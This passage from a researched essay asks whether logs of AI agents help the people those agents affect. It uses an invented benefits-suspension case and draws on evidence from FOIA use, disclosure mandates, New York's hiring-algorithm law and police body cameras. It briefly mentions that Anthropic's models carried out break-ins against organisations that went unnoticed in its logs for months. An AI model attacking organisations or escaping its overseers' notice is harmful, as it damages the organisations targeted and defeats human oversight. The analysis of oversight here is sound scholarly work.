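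Private companies can't conscript anyone or turn their categories into law, as the states in Scott's account can, and some of their customers can leave. Scott thinks large firms standardise the world as much as states do, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". A firm might therefore keep a log only as long as it is worth the storage cost, and it has a reason to delete entries that could help someone sue it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring agent may be in more danger from a missing log than from an intrusive one.

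This difference matters less in the housing case, where the deployer is a public body and the claimant cannot take her claim to a competitor. It also matters less wherever a government can force a company to hand over its logs.

A more important difference is that an agent log describes the conduct of the organisation that keeps it, whereas a census contains very little about the census taker. In this respect the log resembles the Caribbean registers, which recorded what slave owners held, or the official statistics that Indian critics such as Dadabhai Naoroji used to attack British rule from the 1860s. Seltzer and Anderson note that population data have also served as evidence in the trials of Nazi war criminals and before the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Records that an authority made for its own purposes can be used against it, provided they survive and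 an outsider gets hold of them.

A deployer that knows this has a motive that Scott's surveyors lacked, and may behave more like the Bengal landlords. It could log the caseworker's instructions and the claimant's files in detail while leaving out the policy version, or the name of the manager who let the agent suspend payments without approval. Such gaps can also be accidental, as when a designer forgets to include the policy version. Officials also differ in their power over the log. The caseworker is an official to the claimant, but his managers can inspect his work, and he has no more say than the claimant does over what the log contains.

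Szreter would protect people by treating identity records as the private property of the person they describe, closed to companies and, except for public health research, to the state. This rule needs some qualification even for a birth certificate. In an extract published in British Academy Review (2013), he and Breckenridge acknowledge that people cannot vouch for their own identities, so the state that verifies a record also has a stake in it. The rule is even harder to apply to the housing entry, which describes the claimant's wages, the caseworker's haste, the agency's policy and the developer's model. If any one of these parties owned the entry, it would control evidence about the other three.

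## The case that it depends on what a reader can do with the record

A parish register helped an English labourer because a nearby magistrate would act on the entry. The Dutch population cards gave the people listed on them no comparable help once the occupiers controlled the registry. A third view of agent logs, based on differences like this, is that a log favours neither side in itself, and that it helps the claimant in the housing case only if she, or somebody acting for her, can use it to get the agency to change what it did.

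### Information that fits a decision

Much of the theory comes from research on disclosure mandates, which are legal duties to record or publish information so that others can act on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe a cycle that such a law has to complete. An organisation publishes information, people read it, and some of them change what they do. The organisation then has to notice this change, work out the reason and improve its own conduct. A law can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition label might persuade shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar, but their health may not improve if they then eat more of them.

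People tend to use information if it helps them get something they want, if it reaches them when and where they already make the decision, and if they can understand it. The claimant would value her log entry because it concerns her rent, but timing is more of a problem. The obvious time to give her the entry is when the agency tells her that it has stopped her payments, while she can still appeal. US law requires large employers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closure, and workers easily understand the notice, but it usually arrives too late for them to change the employer's mind. An entry that reached the claimant after the appeal deadline would also come too late. She might also not realise that "income rules, version 14" is the part she should dispute.

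The same conditions apply to the organisation, whose managers must care how people respond, find out about the response and interpret it correctly. Of the eight American policies that Fung, Graham and Weil compared, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant hygiene grades had become a routine part of decisions for both readers and organisations. The Transparency Policy Project, which the same researchers direct, looked at 18 policies and concluded that this kind of disclosure fails more often than it succeeds.

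The claimant cannot take her housing claim to another agency the way a diner can walk past a restaurant with a poor grade. But the theory also allows for political pressure as well as lost business, and for intermediaries who read on other people's behalf. An advice charity that collected 50 entries might notice the problem with back pay when no single claimant could.

Organisations also sometimes improve before anyone responds. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) report in *Targeting Transparency* that some chemical companies began cutting pollution before the public or the press reacted. Similarly, an agency that expected a tribunal to read its logs might stop the agent from suspending payments late on a Friday, which would help claimants who never saw an entry. But organisations can also improve only what others measure. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to publish some of their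 safety results may turn away high-risk patients. A benefits agency could likewise move its most doubtful decisions out of the agent's workflow, where they would leave no entry.

### Voice and teeth

Pressure from readers may not be enough if nobody in authority has to respond. In *Social Accountability*, Fox (2015) re-examined research, mainly 25 quantitative evaluations, on attempts to improve public services by giving citizens information or having them help monitor those services. Fox calls citizens' ability to make demands "voice" and the state's capacity to respond "teeth". Projects that gave people information and hoped they would organise had mixed results, while those that also made it safer for people to act together and made officials more responsive looked more promising.

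Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, researchers and an education charity told parents how well local children were learning. Parents came to the meetings but became no more involved with the public schools. Each village had an education committee meant to oversee the schools, but 92 per cent of villagers had not known it existed, and a quarter of the parents on these committees denied being members. The information covered the children's results but not the teachers' work, so it gave parents little to demand.

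In Uganda, by contrast, villagers received information about how their health workers were performing, then met with them to agree on specific improvements. Infant mortality fell by 33 per cent. A later comparison found that similar efforts did not work without the information about staff behaviour, though that information was not sufficient by itself. The Uttar Pradesh result is a warning about logs that record a lot about the claimant's earnings but little about the agency's rules.

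Another Indian experiment suggests that simply requesting a record can get results. Officials ignored most poor applicants for food ration cards, but applicants who also filed formal requests about the progress of their applications consistently succeeded. Only bribery was as effective. The researchers suspected that officials feared that breaking the information law, which also carried small fines, would hurt their careers. If that is right, the applicants gained more from the officials' obligation to answer than from the answers. A claimant who quoted ACT-20931 in a formal request might likewise get somebody to look at her case before she had read the entry.

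Bovens points out that consequences can be informal. In an Indonesian experiment on village road projects, for example, central audits cut the estimated share of money that went missing by eight percentage points, from 24 per cent, though they rarely led to official penalties. According to Fox, the audits worked mainly because officials expected their neighbours to hear the findings. Officials at a benefits agency may care less than village officials about what their neighbours think.

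Speaking up also carries risks that designers of such schemes tend to overlook. Indian media have reported the killing of at least 50 people who had requested information from the government. The claimant is in far less danger, but she depends on the agency for next month's payment, so she may hesitate to accuse it of a mistake. People under scrutiny can also adapt. When Indian villagers began checking wage payments on public works, some corrupt officials appear to have switched to manipulating the bills for materials.

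Fox's review is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Fox divided the projects into weaker and stronger approaches after their results were known, which makes it easier to find a division that fits. Fox also accepts that the successful cases don't prove a general rule. A better test would be to classify new projects first and then check which ones worked.

### Seeing a system without being able to govern it

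Even a reader with access to everything may not know what to change. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limits to the idea that people can govern a computer system by looking inside it. An organisation can publish so much that readers miss the part that matters. Disclosure can leave investigation to individuals who lack the time or skill for it, and it may achieve little against an organisation that can tolerate bad publicity. When image-recognition systems mislabelled people, even the engineers who had built them could not say precisely where the fault lay.

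Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how its people, rules and software work together. In the housing case, the log shows that the caseworker told the agent to clear the income flags before the weekend. It doesn't show how many claims he had to finish that week, who set the target, or why the agency adopted version 14. An investigator would have to interview people and read other documents to find out.

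This is a problem for both of the other views. Supporters of logging rely on overseers to understand the logs, while critics worry about how much power reading them gives overseers. Anthropic held the records of its models' break-ins for months without noticing the break-ins, so having a log does not amount to control. But the argument is weaker when the mistake is simple. The claimant could spot a conflict between the phone note and the agent's stated reason without understanding the model.

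### Seven stages from permission to challenge

Shi and DiFranzo apply this thinking to agents. They follow an action through seven stages and ask whether each stage connects to the next. For instance, a checker may notice a mistake but have no authority to stop the action.

The table shows how many of the 63 public documents in the review described each stage. It uses the review's count for limits on the agent's authority as the permission figure, and the count for the tools the agent acts through as the action figure.

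| Stage | What it means in the housing case | Clearly described | Clearly or partly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who allowed the agent to suspend payments, and for which claims | 17 | 55 |
| Action | The tool call that suspended claim 7731 | 40 | 55 |
| Trace | The log entry | 37 | 60 |
| Checkpoint | A pause for approval before the suspension takes effect | 6 | 46 |
| Validation | A check of the claimant's earnings that does not rely on the agent's own reasoning | 4 | 40 |
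| Recovery | Restoring the payments and making up for any loss | 2 | 40 |
| Contestation | A review that the claimant can start | 1 | 29 |

The contrast between 37 clear traces and one clear route to challenge is partly due to the coding rules. A history of the agent's actions counted as a trace, but a feedback form counted as a clear route to challenge only if the document also explained how someone would review the complaint. If partial descriptions count too, the figures are 60 and 29. So nearly half of the documents described a route to challenge at least partially, but almost none explained the process well enough for a reader to follow it.

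Thirty documents clearly showed effects on third parties, meaning people other than the user. Shi and DiFranzo found that recognising these effects rarely led to any procedure for the people affected, such as a notice or an identifier they could quote. This is perhaps the most relevant result for the claimant, because it suggests that designers often know people like her exist but don't plan for their complaints.

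These counts are weak evidence about deployed agents because they come from one main coder and a sample chosen for its technical detail. They also depend on the mix of documents. Researchers had little reason to discuss appeals, and none of the 46 research papers clearly described a route to challenge, compared with one of the 17 other documents. Public documents can make an agent look better than it is, since an agency's staff may ignore a well-documented checkpoint.

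The seven stages still help show what a log cannot replace. A checkpoint protects the claimant before she loses any money, without her having to read anything. An excellent trace can help her recover the payments later, but it will not undo an eviction in the meantime. Shi and DiFranzo argue that detailed traces can even substitute for accountability, when the deployer skips supervising each step and leaves the people affected to find and prove its mistakes after the damage is done. Their count of documents is consistent with this argument but cannot show how often this happens.

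### An invented example with 10,000 claimants

A simple calculation shows how much can go wrong between a log entry and a correction. Suppose that version 14 causes 10,000 wrongful suspensions. All of the figures here are invented. The agency notifies 30 per cent of the claimants that an agent suspended their payments and that they can ask for the entry. Half of those claimants obtain it, half of the people who obtain it understand it well enough to identify the mistake, and 20 per cent of those who understand it win a correction:

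10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 150

The number of claimants falls from 10,000 to 3,000, then 1,500, 750 and finally 150. The other 9,850 are still without money they should have received, even though the agency logged every suspension perfectly.

Suppose the agency now ensures that every claimant receives a notice, obtains the entry and understands it. If only 20 per cent then win a correction, the total number of corrections rises to 2,000. If the agency instead leaves the information as it was but a tribunal corrects every case that reaches it, the total is 750. Better information helps more with these figures, but 8,000 people still get no correction. With different figures, the tribunal could help more.

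Each percentage has to be a share of the people who completed the previous step. Measuring each step separately among all claimants and multiplying the results would probably give too low a total, because a claimant with a good adviser is likely to do better at every stage. For the same reason, the 150 people who succeed would probably include few of those who had no help.

The agency doesn't have to take any of these steps. It can search the log for every suspension under version 14 in which the payroll record included back pay, and find all 10,000 cases at once. It could then restore everyone's payments. It could just as easily use the same log to rank caseworkers by speed or look for claimants with undeclared earnings.

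The calculation leaves out the possibility that a single successful case might produce a ruling that forces the agency to review every suspension under version 14. If each of the 150 successful claimants had an independent 1 per cent chance of obtaining such a ruling, the chance of at least one ruling would be 1 − 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or about 78 per cent. With only 15 successful claimants, it would be about 14 per cent. The true chance would probably be lower in both cases, because claims about the same rule tend to succeed or fail together, and the agency could settle the most threatening ones early. Even so, individual claimants could achieve much more if a tribunal can order a general review than if it can only correct the case in front of it.

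### Where the three views disagree

If the conditional view is right, a duty to keep logs may do little for the people affected. In the example, a law that required complete logs but did nothing about notice, access or appeals would mostly give the agency a better search tool. Supporters of logging would have to judge such a law by how many mistakes people managed to correct rather than by how many actions the deployer recorded.

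Critics would have to concede that holding a record doesn't determine who benefits from it. Deleting the agency's log would stop officials from searching it for claimants with health problems, but it could also deprive the 150 claimants of their evidence and everyone else of the chance of a general ruling. Critics could still reply that the conditions favour the holder from the start. The agency already has trained staff, search tools and the power to act, while the claimant has to acquire these or find somebody who has them.

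A weakness of the conditional view is that its supporters can explain any failure afterwards by pointing to a missing condition, and any success by saying the conditions were present. For the view to be useful, they have to say in advance which conditions matter, and count it against the view if a log that meets them still doesn't help.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate, such as how many affected people use a record when they have a right to it, and whether charities, journalists or lawyers read the records of those who don't. If very few people use their records and nobody reads them on their behalf, the conditional view gives affected people little more reason for optimism than the critics' view does.

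The three views also differ on what holders will do when they find a mistake that nobody has complained about. Supporters would expect many holders to correct it. Critics would expect them to leave it alone unless they stood to gain. On the conditional view, they would correct it mainly when an outsider could find out and force them to. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had attacked, which supports the first prediction, but one company's conduct in a case that was already attracting attention can't show what an agency would do about 10,000 underpaid claimants.

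The most direct test of the conditional view would compare similar records in places with and without an independent body that can order corrections. If the view is right, there should be many more corrections in the first group. Critics would expect a smaller difference, because an authority that controls the record can also limit what the independent body sees. It would therefore help to know whether organisations start leaving out the entries most likely to be used against them once outsiders gain the right to read the records.

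## Who uses information that the law makes public

Researchers have counted the users of several kinds of information that American laws make available. None of this information came from agent logs, but some of it resembles them, especially the files that government agencies keep on individuals. The fullest counts concern the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, which lets anyone request any federal agency record for any reason and gives the agency 20 working days to reply. The agency may withhold some records, for example to protect national security or somebody else's privacy. Agencies log the requests they receive, and researchers can use the Act to obtain those logs.

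### Businesses and the firms that resell records

Congress expected journalists to be among the main users of the Act. The legal scholar Margaret Kwoka checked this against request logs from six agencies in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) and found that businesses dominated at some of them. Kwoka's shorter essay, *Inside FOIA, Inc.* (2016), reports that in 2013 commercial requesters made 69 per cent of the requests at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and 79 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the essay gives 85 per cent in one passage and three quarters in another. The lower figure is probably right, because a chart in Kwoka (2022), a set of slides on the Act's fees, appears to show 74.9 per cent.

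Most of these requesters wanted routine facts for a business decision. Consulting firms asked the EPA about environmental hazards on a particular property before a client bought it. Other firms asked the SEC whether it had investigated the target company in a deal, and a reply that it had no records could be as informative as a file. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys military supplies, mostly received requests for summaries of bids for government contracts.

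Some firms request records in bulk and charge for access to a database of them, at prices that Kwoka thinks only business insiders will pay. Max Galka, who runs the website FOIA Mapper, analysed 229,000 requests to 85 agencies. WNYC Studios reported in an interview with him that five companies had made 11 per cent of them, almost all to the SEC. The public pays for nearly all of the work of answering requests. In 2013 the FDA spent about $33.6 million on FOIA and recovered about $328,000 from commercial requesters.

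These uses are legal, and some are beneficial, since a buyer who learns about contaminated land can avoid it. But the resellers profit partly because everyone else has to request the records one at a time. The EPA removed much of that advantage for its own records. About 80 per cent of the requests it received were about a specific address, so it built a free online tool that gives anyone the same results as a formal request. The agency in the housing case could publish version 14 of its income rules just as easily, but it could not publish the claimant's log entry, because that reveals her wages and hospital stay.

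### People who want their own files

At agencies that enforce laws or provide benefits, Kwoka's *First-Person FOIA* (2018) found a very different group of users. They were seeking records about themselves, either directly or through a lawyer or other representative. Kwoka had to identify many of these requests indirectly. Agencies black out the subject of a request in their logs if it would reveal private information about someone, and hardly anyone except that person or a representative could obtain such a file. A blacked-out subject therefore almost always means that someone was requesting their own records.

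| Agency | Requests in its log for fiscal year 2015 | Share from people seeking their own files | Records they mostly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and Immigration Services | 165,233 | 99% | Immigration files |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 100,762 | 98% | Immigration files |
| Customs and Border Protection | 53,917 | About 97%, presumed | Immigration files |
| Veterans Health Administration | 26,395 | At least 77% | Medical records |
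| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | 17,025 | Nearly all of the 95% that sought complaint files | Files on discrimination complaints |

Kwoka chose agencies that seemed likely to receive many such requests, so these shares don't describe the government as a whole. *It Is Not the News Media* (2021), a chapter of Kwoka's book on the Act, gives a wider count of 577,892 requests to 60 agencies in 2016, or 73 per cent of the federal total. People seeking their own files made 67 per cent of these requests and commercial requesters only 8 per cent. Kwoka could not classify another 23 per cent.

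Galka's results look quite different from Kwoka's. Wagner and Cuillier (2024), in *Tale of two requesters*, compare the two counts and report that Galka attributed 39.0 per cent of requests to businesses, 17.7 per cent to lawyers and 20.1 per cent to private citizens. Some of the difference comes from labelling, because Kwoka counts a lawyer who requests a client's immigration file as seeking a personal file, while Galka counts all lawyers separately. But even if every lawyer and private citizen in Galka's data wanted a personal file, they would account for only about 38 per cent of requests. The mix of agencies probably explains much of the rest. The immigration agencies receive so many requests that businesses would have a much larger share in a sample that included fewer of them.

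The latest government figures suggest that most requests are still for personal files. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts 1,707,197 requests in fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as in 2015. It doesn't classify the requesters, but 60 per cent of the requests went to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the three immigration agencies. In 2015 those three agencies received 95 per cent of the department's requests, nearly all for personal files. If that is still roughly true, people seeking immigration records make more than half of all federal requests.

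The common complaint that businesses have taken over the Act is accurate at some agencies and badly wrong at others. Ordinary people request records in very large numbers when they need them for their own cases. Immigration lawyers told Kwoka that they use the files to check what a client has previously told officials, find errors in the government's charges, and learn whether an old encounter at the border counts as a deportation. A worker who complains of discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission receives only a summary of its investigation. If she decides to sue, she needs the Act to get the evidence her employer submitted.

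Most people don't request information alone. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 28 per cent of requests came from someone who listed no organisation. Sixty-seven organisations each made more than 100 requests in the year, and all of them appeared to be law firms. The housing claimant might therefore be much more likely to use her log entry if she had a lawyer or an advice charity, though we cannot tell from a count of requests how many people without one gave up.

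Kwoka's category also includes some people with opposing interests. The two most frequent requesters at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission were Ogletree Deakins and Littler Mendelson, law firms that mainly represent employers. Once a worker has sued, the accused employer can also request the complaint file. Kwoka reasons that because such lawsuits are comparatively rare, workers must make the great majority of these requests, but the logs don't distinguish workers' requests from employers'. At the Veterans Health Administration, some requests came from companies that collect medical records for insurers deciding whom to cover. The veterans had authorised these requests, presumably because they wanted coverage, but the insurers could use the files to deny it.

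Even people who obtain their files may get them too late. In April 2014 a lawyer requested the records of a Salvadoran man, known in court papers as WM, to prove that he had registered in time for permission to stay in the United States. The government deported him before it sent the file in June. The file showed that officials had ended his protected status by mistake. Every immigration lawyer Kwoka interviewed had received records too late to help a client, and clients in detention almost never got theirs before their cases ended.

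According to the Department of Justice, the average time to process a simple request rose from 23 days in 2015 to 49 in 2025, and the number of overdue requests more than tripled to 339,671. A 49-day wait could easily outlast a benefits claimant's deadline to appeal.

### The few who read on behalf of others

Journalists and campaigners might look for a faulty rule on the claimant's behalf, but they make few of the requests. Journalists made 7.6 per cent of requests in FOIA Mapper's *Who Uses FOIA?*, the published version of Galka's analysis, and the news media made 2.6 per cent in Kwoka's wider count. In 2015, Immigration and Customs Enforcement received one request from the *New York Times* and eight from the Associated Press.

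A small share of requests can still do a lot of good. The news organisation ProPublica requested the letters that the US health department sends when it closes an investigation into a breach of medical privacy. Its reporters compared them and found that the department rarely fined anyone and closed cases with a letter even for repeat offenders. A patient who received one of these letters could not have known that. A reporter could look for the mistake in version 14 in the same way, but the agency would first have to remove the claimants' details from its logs.

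Wagner and Cuillier surveyed 330 people who had requested public records from any level of American government. Journalists, academics, charities and private individuals reported a lower chance of receiving what they asked for than lawyers and commercial requesters did. One possible reason is that businesses tend to request the same standard documents repeatedly, which an agency can find quickly, while a reporter investigating an agency asks for something unusual and possibly embarrassing.

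*The document divide* (Cuillier and Wagner, 2025) uses the same survey to describe the requesters. About 88 per cent had a university degree, 68 per cent earned more than $80,000 a year, and 88 per cent were white, compared with 73 per cent of the population. Lawyers were the most likely to sue over a refusal, and private citizens were among the least likely. Cuillier and Wagner also cite earlier work in which people of higher social status were more likely to get the records they wanted and paid lower copying fees. They conclude that a "document divide" lets advantaged people extend their advantage.

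That conclusion probably doesn't hold for everyone who uses these laws. The researchers found their respondents through a service for filing requests, professional email lists, and agency logs that named the requester. Agencies usually black out the names of people seeking their own files, so the survey must have missed most of the largest group of federal users. That group includes immigrants facing deportation, who are unlikely to resemble the respondents. The survey is better evidence about people who request records to investigate the government. It suggests that claimants would depend on readers who are mostly better off than they are.

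### Contract terms and restaurant grades

Hardly anyone reads the terms of an online contract, even though they are available immediately, without a request. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. According to a 2009 version of the paper, many economists had argued that a few careful shoppers would protect those who never read the terms, because sellers would offer fair terms to keep the careful shoppers' business. But so few shoppers read the terms that a seller would lose little business if they all left.

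Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the software however one-sided the terms were.

Unlike the immigrant, the software shopper has no dispute yet and no realistic chance of changing the terms. The housing claimant is in the shopper's position when she first applies for benefits, but closer to the immigrant's after her payments stop.

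Restaurant hygiene grades reach people as they decide where to eat. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display in their windows a letter grade from their latest inspection. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. The study became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that disclosure can protect the public.

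The legal scholar Daniel Ho has challenged it on two grounds. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the health result with more data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. This undermines the claim that the cards prevented illness, though diners may still have paid attention to them.

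Ho also objects to the grades themselves. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which draws on more than 700,000 inspections, reports that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, and that a good score in New York barely predicted how clean the restaurant would be later. A diner could understand such a grade at once but learn almost nothing from it. A benefits agency could similarly put a reassuring label such as "decision checked" on nearly every log entry.

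### Who reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of pollution from individual industrial sites. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. Congress wanted to inform the people living near these sites, but the clearest early reaction came from investors.

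In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. Investors may have been more worried about lawsuits and clean-up costs than about anybody's health, but in this case their interests matched the residents'.

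Residents showed less sign of reacting. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, found that the published figures had virtually no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. People may not have seen the data, or they may already have known which plants were dirty. House prices are also an imperfect measure, since a resident can complain to a company or join a campaign without moving. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that publication alone makes the people nearest to a harm its main overseers.

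Companies reported releasing far less over the following decade, which looks like a success regardless of who caused it. But some of the reported reductions may not have happened. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings. The comparison was possible only because the monitors did not belong to the companies. The housing agency would also be reporting on itself, and it has no shareholders who might be alarmed by what it reports.

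### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closer to AI agents than the other laws in this comparison. It covers employers that use automated tools to replace or substantially assist human judgement in choosing whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must calculate how often the tool favours candidates of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool.

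Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer that uses no tool covered by the law has nothing to publish, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. The title refers to this problem, since an applicant who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignored the law.

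The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city department in charge of enforcement had relied mostly on complaints and received very few. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases in the same group.

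The shortage of complaints is therefore weak evidence that applicants were content. An applicant may not know that a tool screened her, or may know but be unable to reach the right office to complain. The published summary would not help her much either, because it compares average results for large groups and doesn't show why the tool rejected her or give her anything specific to correct. A record of her own application could do both, but the law doesn't require the employer to give her one.

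### Whether disclosure needs readers

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure mandates usually fail and that better drafting will rarely save them. For a mandate to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, organisations have to explain it well, and people have to read, understand and use it. A disclosure may be too long or complicated to absorb. Even a short one competes with all the others a person receives, and few people want to study every decision they make. Simplifying the form is of limited help when the choice itself is complicated. Lawmakers keep passing mandates, they argue, because mandates look helpful, cost the government little and provoke less opposition than rules about how organisations must behave.

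Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument mainly concerns information given to people who did not ask for it. It fits contract terms almost perfectly but fits requests for personal files much less well, because hundreds of thousands of people a year seek out long, technical documents and often have a lawyer read them. Their warning therefore applies more to a leaflet explaining a benefits agency's use of agents than to a claimant's right to her own log entry. It still applies to the entry if lawmakers offer her that right instead of requiring a person to approve suspensions.

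Disclosure can work even when very few people read it. *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews evidence that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but changes the behaviour of those who must provide it. Organisations may overestimate how closely anyone is looking, or may dislike what they have to reveal. When the United States made food companies list trans fats on their labels, for example, many companies changed their recipes, which also helped shoppers who never read a label.

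Disclosure can also make the people who disclose behave worse. In experiments that Loewenstein and his co-authors discuss, some advisers gave more biased advice after they disclosed a conflict of interest, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. A caseworker might likewise approve an agent's suspensions with less care if every letter included a notice that claimants could ask for the log.

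The most relevant evidence for the housing case may come from drinking water, because households can't change their water company, just as the claimant can't change her benefits agency. Cuillier and Wagner cite *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), in which Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied water suppliers in Massachusetts. Larger suppliers had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Bennear and Olmstead estimate that this requirement cut those suppliers' violations of drinking-water rules by 30 to 44 per cent.

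Customers could not have caused this by going elsewhere, so the suppliers must have been responding to something else, such as embarrassment, complaints or political pressure. But the reports covered breaches of limits that regulators could already enforce. An agency might respond much less if it had to disclose how often its AI agent broke the agency's own rules but nobody could penalise it.

### What ordinary people use

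The American evidence suggests that people are most likely to use records that concern their own case and could change its result. This seems to matter more than whether a record is short or easy to get. People request immigration files in vast numbers, though the files are long and slow to arrive, while almost nobody opens a software licence, even though it takes one click. Having a lawyer also appears to matter a great deal. Where people have no case of their own, as with restaurant grades, the timing and simplicity that Fung, Graham and Weil emphasise probably matter more.

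These patterns come from a handful of laws that differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish how much any one feature contributes. Kwoka's FOIA counts show how many requests sought immigration files, but not what proportion of the people who needed their files asked for them. If 200,000 people requested a file, the logs would look the same whether 200,000 or a million needed one. The invented example of 10,000 housing claimants depends heavily on that proportion.

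If benefits agencies had to release their agent logs on request, the most likely users would be claimants with an ongoing dispute and the advisers who represent them. Companies that sell agents would have a commercial reason to study how competitors' products perform. Far fewer requests would come from people looking for mistakes that affect everybody, and those requests might be the hardest to fulfill because they would involve other people's private details.

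A claimant also has to know there is something to request. An immigrant facing deportation can be fairly sure that the government has a file on her, but a person whose benefits stop or whose job application fails may assume that a human made the decision. New York's experience suggests that organisations can easily avoid a legal duty to tell her that one did not.

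## What happens when the record stays with the organisation in charge

A benefits agency that runs its own AI agent will usually also keep the agent's log. Other organisations have kept similar records for years, and their use of them gives some indication of what an agency might do with the housing claimant's entry. There is enough evidence to compare four of these recording systems.

| System | Stated purpose | Who kept the record | Who used it most easily |
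|---|---|---|---|
| Police body cameras, United States | Calmer encounters, and evidence for complaints and trials | The police department | Police and prosecutors |
| Electronic logging devices in trucks, United States | Preventing tired driving | The trucking company | Managers and roadside inspectors |
| Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system | Accurate branch accounts | Fujitsu, which built and ran the system | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
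| Tesla's crash data | Tesla's own engineering | Tesla, with a copy in the car | Tesla |

Two of the four cases are well known because they ended in court, so they don't show how often record-keepers behave badly. They are more useful for understanding why the people affected could not use the existing record.

### Police body cameras

In 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown, a Black 18-year-old. Police and witnesses disagreed about what happened, and the officer wasn't wearing a camera. Cities across the country then began buying cameras for their officers. The Lab @ DC's *About The Project*, by the city research team that helped evaluate the cameras in Washington, DC, gives two reasons for using them: people might behave more peacefully in front of a camera, and the footage might help resolve complaints and court cases.

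*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, found little effect from the cameras on behaviour in Washington. The police department chose 1,189 of 2,224 officers at random to receive cameras in 2015 and 2016. Over about seven months, officers with cameras recorded 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year than officers without them, and received 57 more complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for force runs from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. The cameras had no significant effect on arrests or court outcomes either.

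Officers with cameras used them, uploading about 665 videos a year each. A more serious objection is that officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have influenced both groups. But Yokum and colleagues found no change in force or complaints in either group after the cameras arrived. They relied on officers' own reports of force, so they would have missed a fall in unreported force, and they could follow court outcomes only for the original charges.

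*Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) cites more encouraging results from elsewhere, including several recent large studies in which cameras substantially reduced deadly force by police and another in which they reduced complaints. The effect of cameras may depend partly on what supervisors do with the footage. In 2017, cameras recorded the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin pressing his knee into the necks of a handcuffed woman and a 14-year-old boy. According to ProPublica, supervisors had access to both recordings and cleared him each time. Three years later, he murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck.

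For *Body Worn Cameras and the Courts* (2016), Merola, Lum and colleagues surveyed a largely random sample of 1,005 state prosecutors' offices and received 321 replies. Among offices in areas where police used body cameras, 92.6 per cent had used footage to prosecute a member of the public, and 8.3 per cent had used it to prosecute a police officer.

Merola and colleagues warn against comparing these two figures directly, because prosecutors charge far more civilians than officers. The figures also don't show whether footage makes an officer who broke the law more likely to face charges. They do suggest that a technology many people had supported as a check on the police had become an ordinary tool for prosecuting civilians. Of the lead prosecutors, 62.7 per cent expected the footage to help the prosecution more than the defence.

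In North Carolina, though, the footage also helped many defendants. Harrington and Shaffer linked a survey of 203 prosecutors to the 505,787 cases those prosecutors had handled, and compared places that adopted cameras at different times. The timing depended mostly on funding. After cameras were introduced, the incarceration rate fell by 10.5 per cent for Black people and rose by a statistically insignificant 2 per cent for white people. The racial gap in incarceration shrank by 14 per cent.

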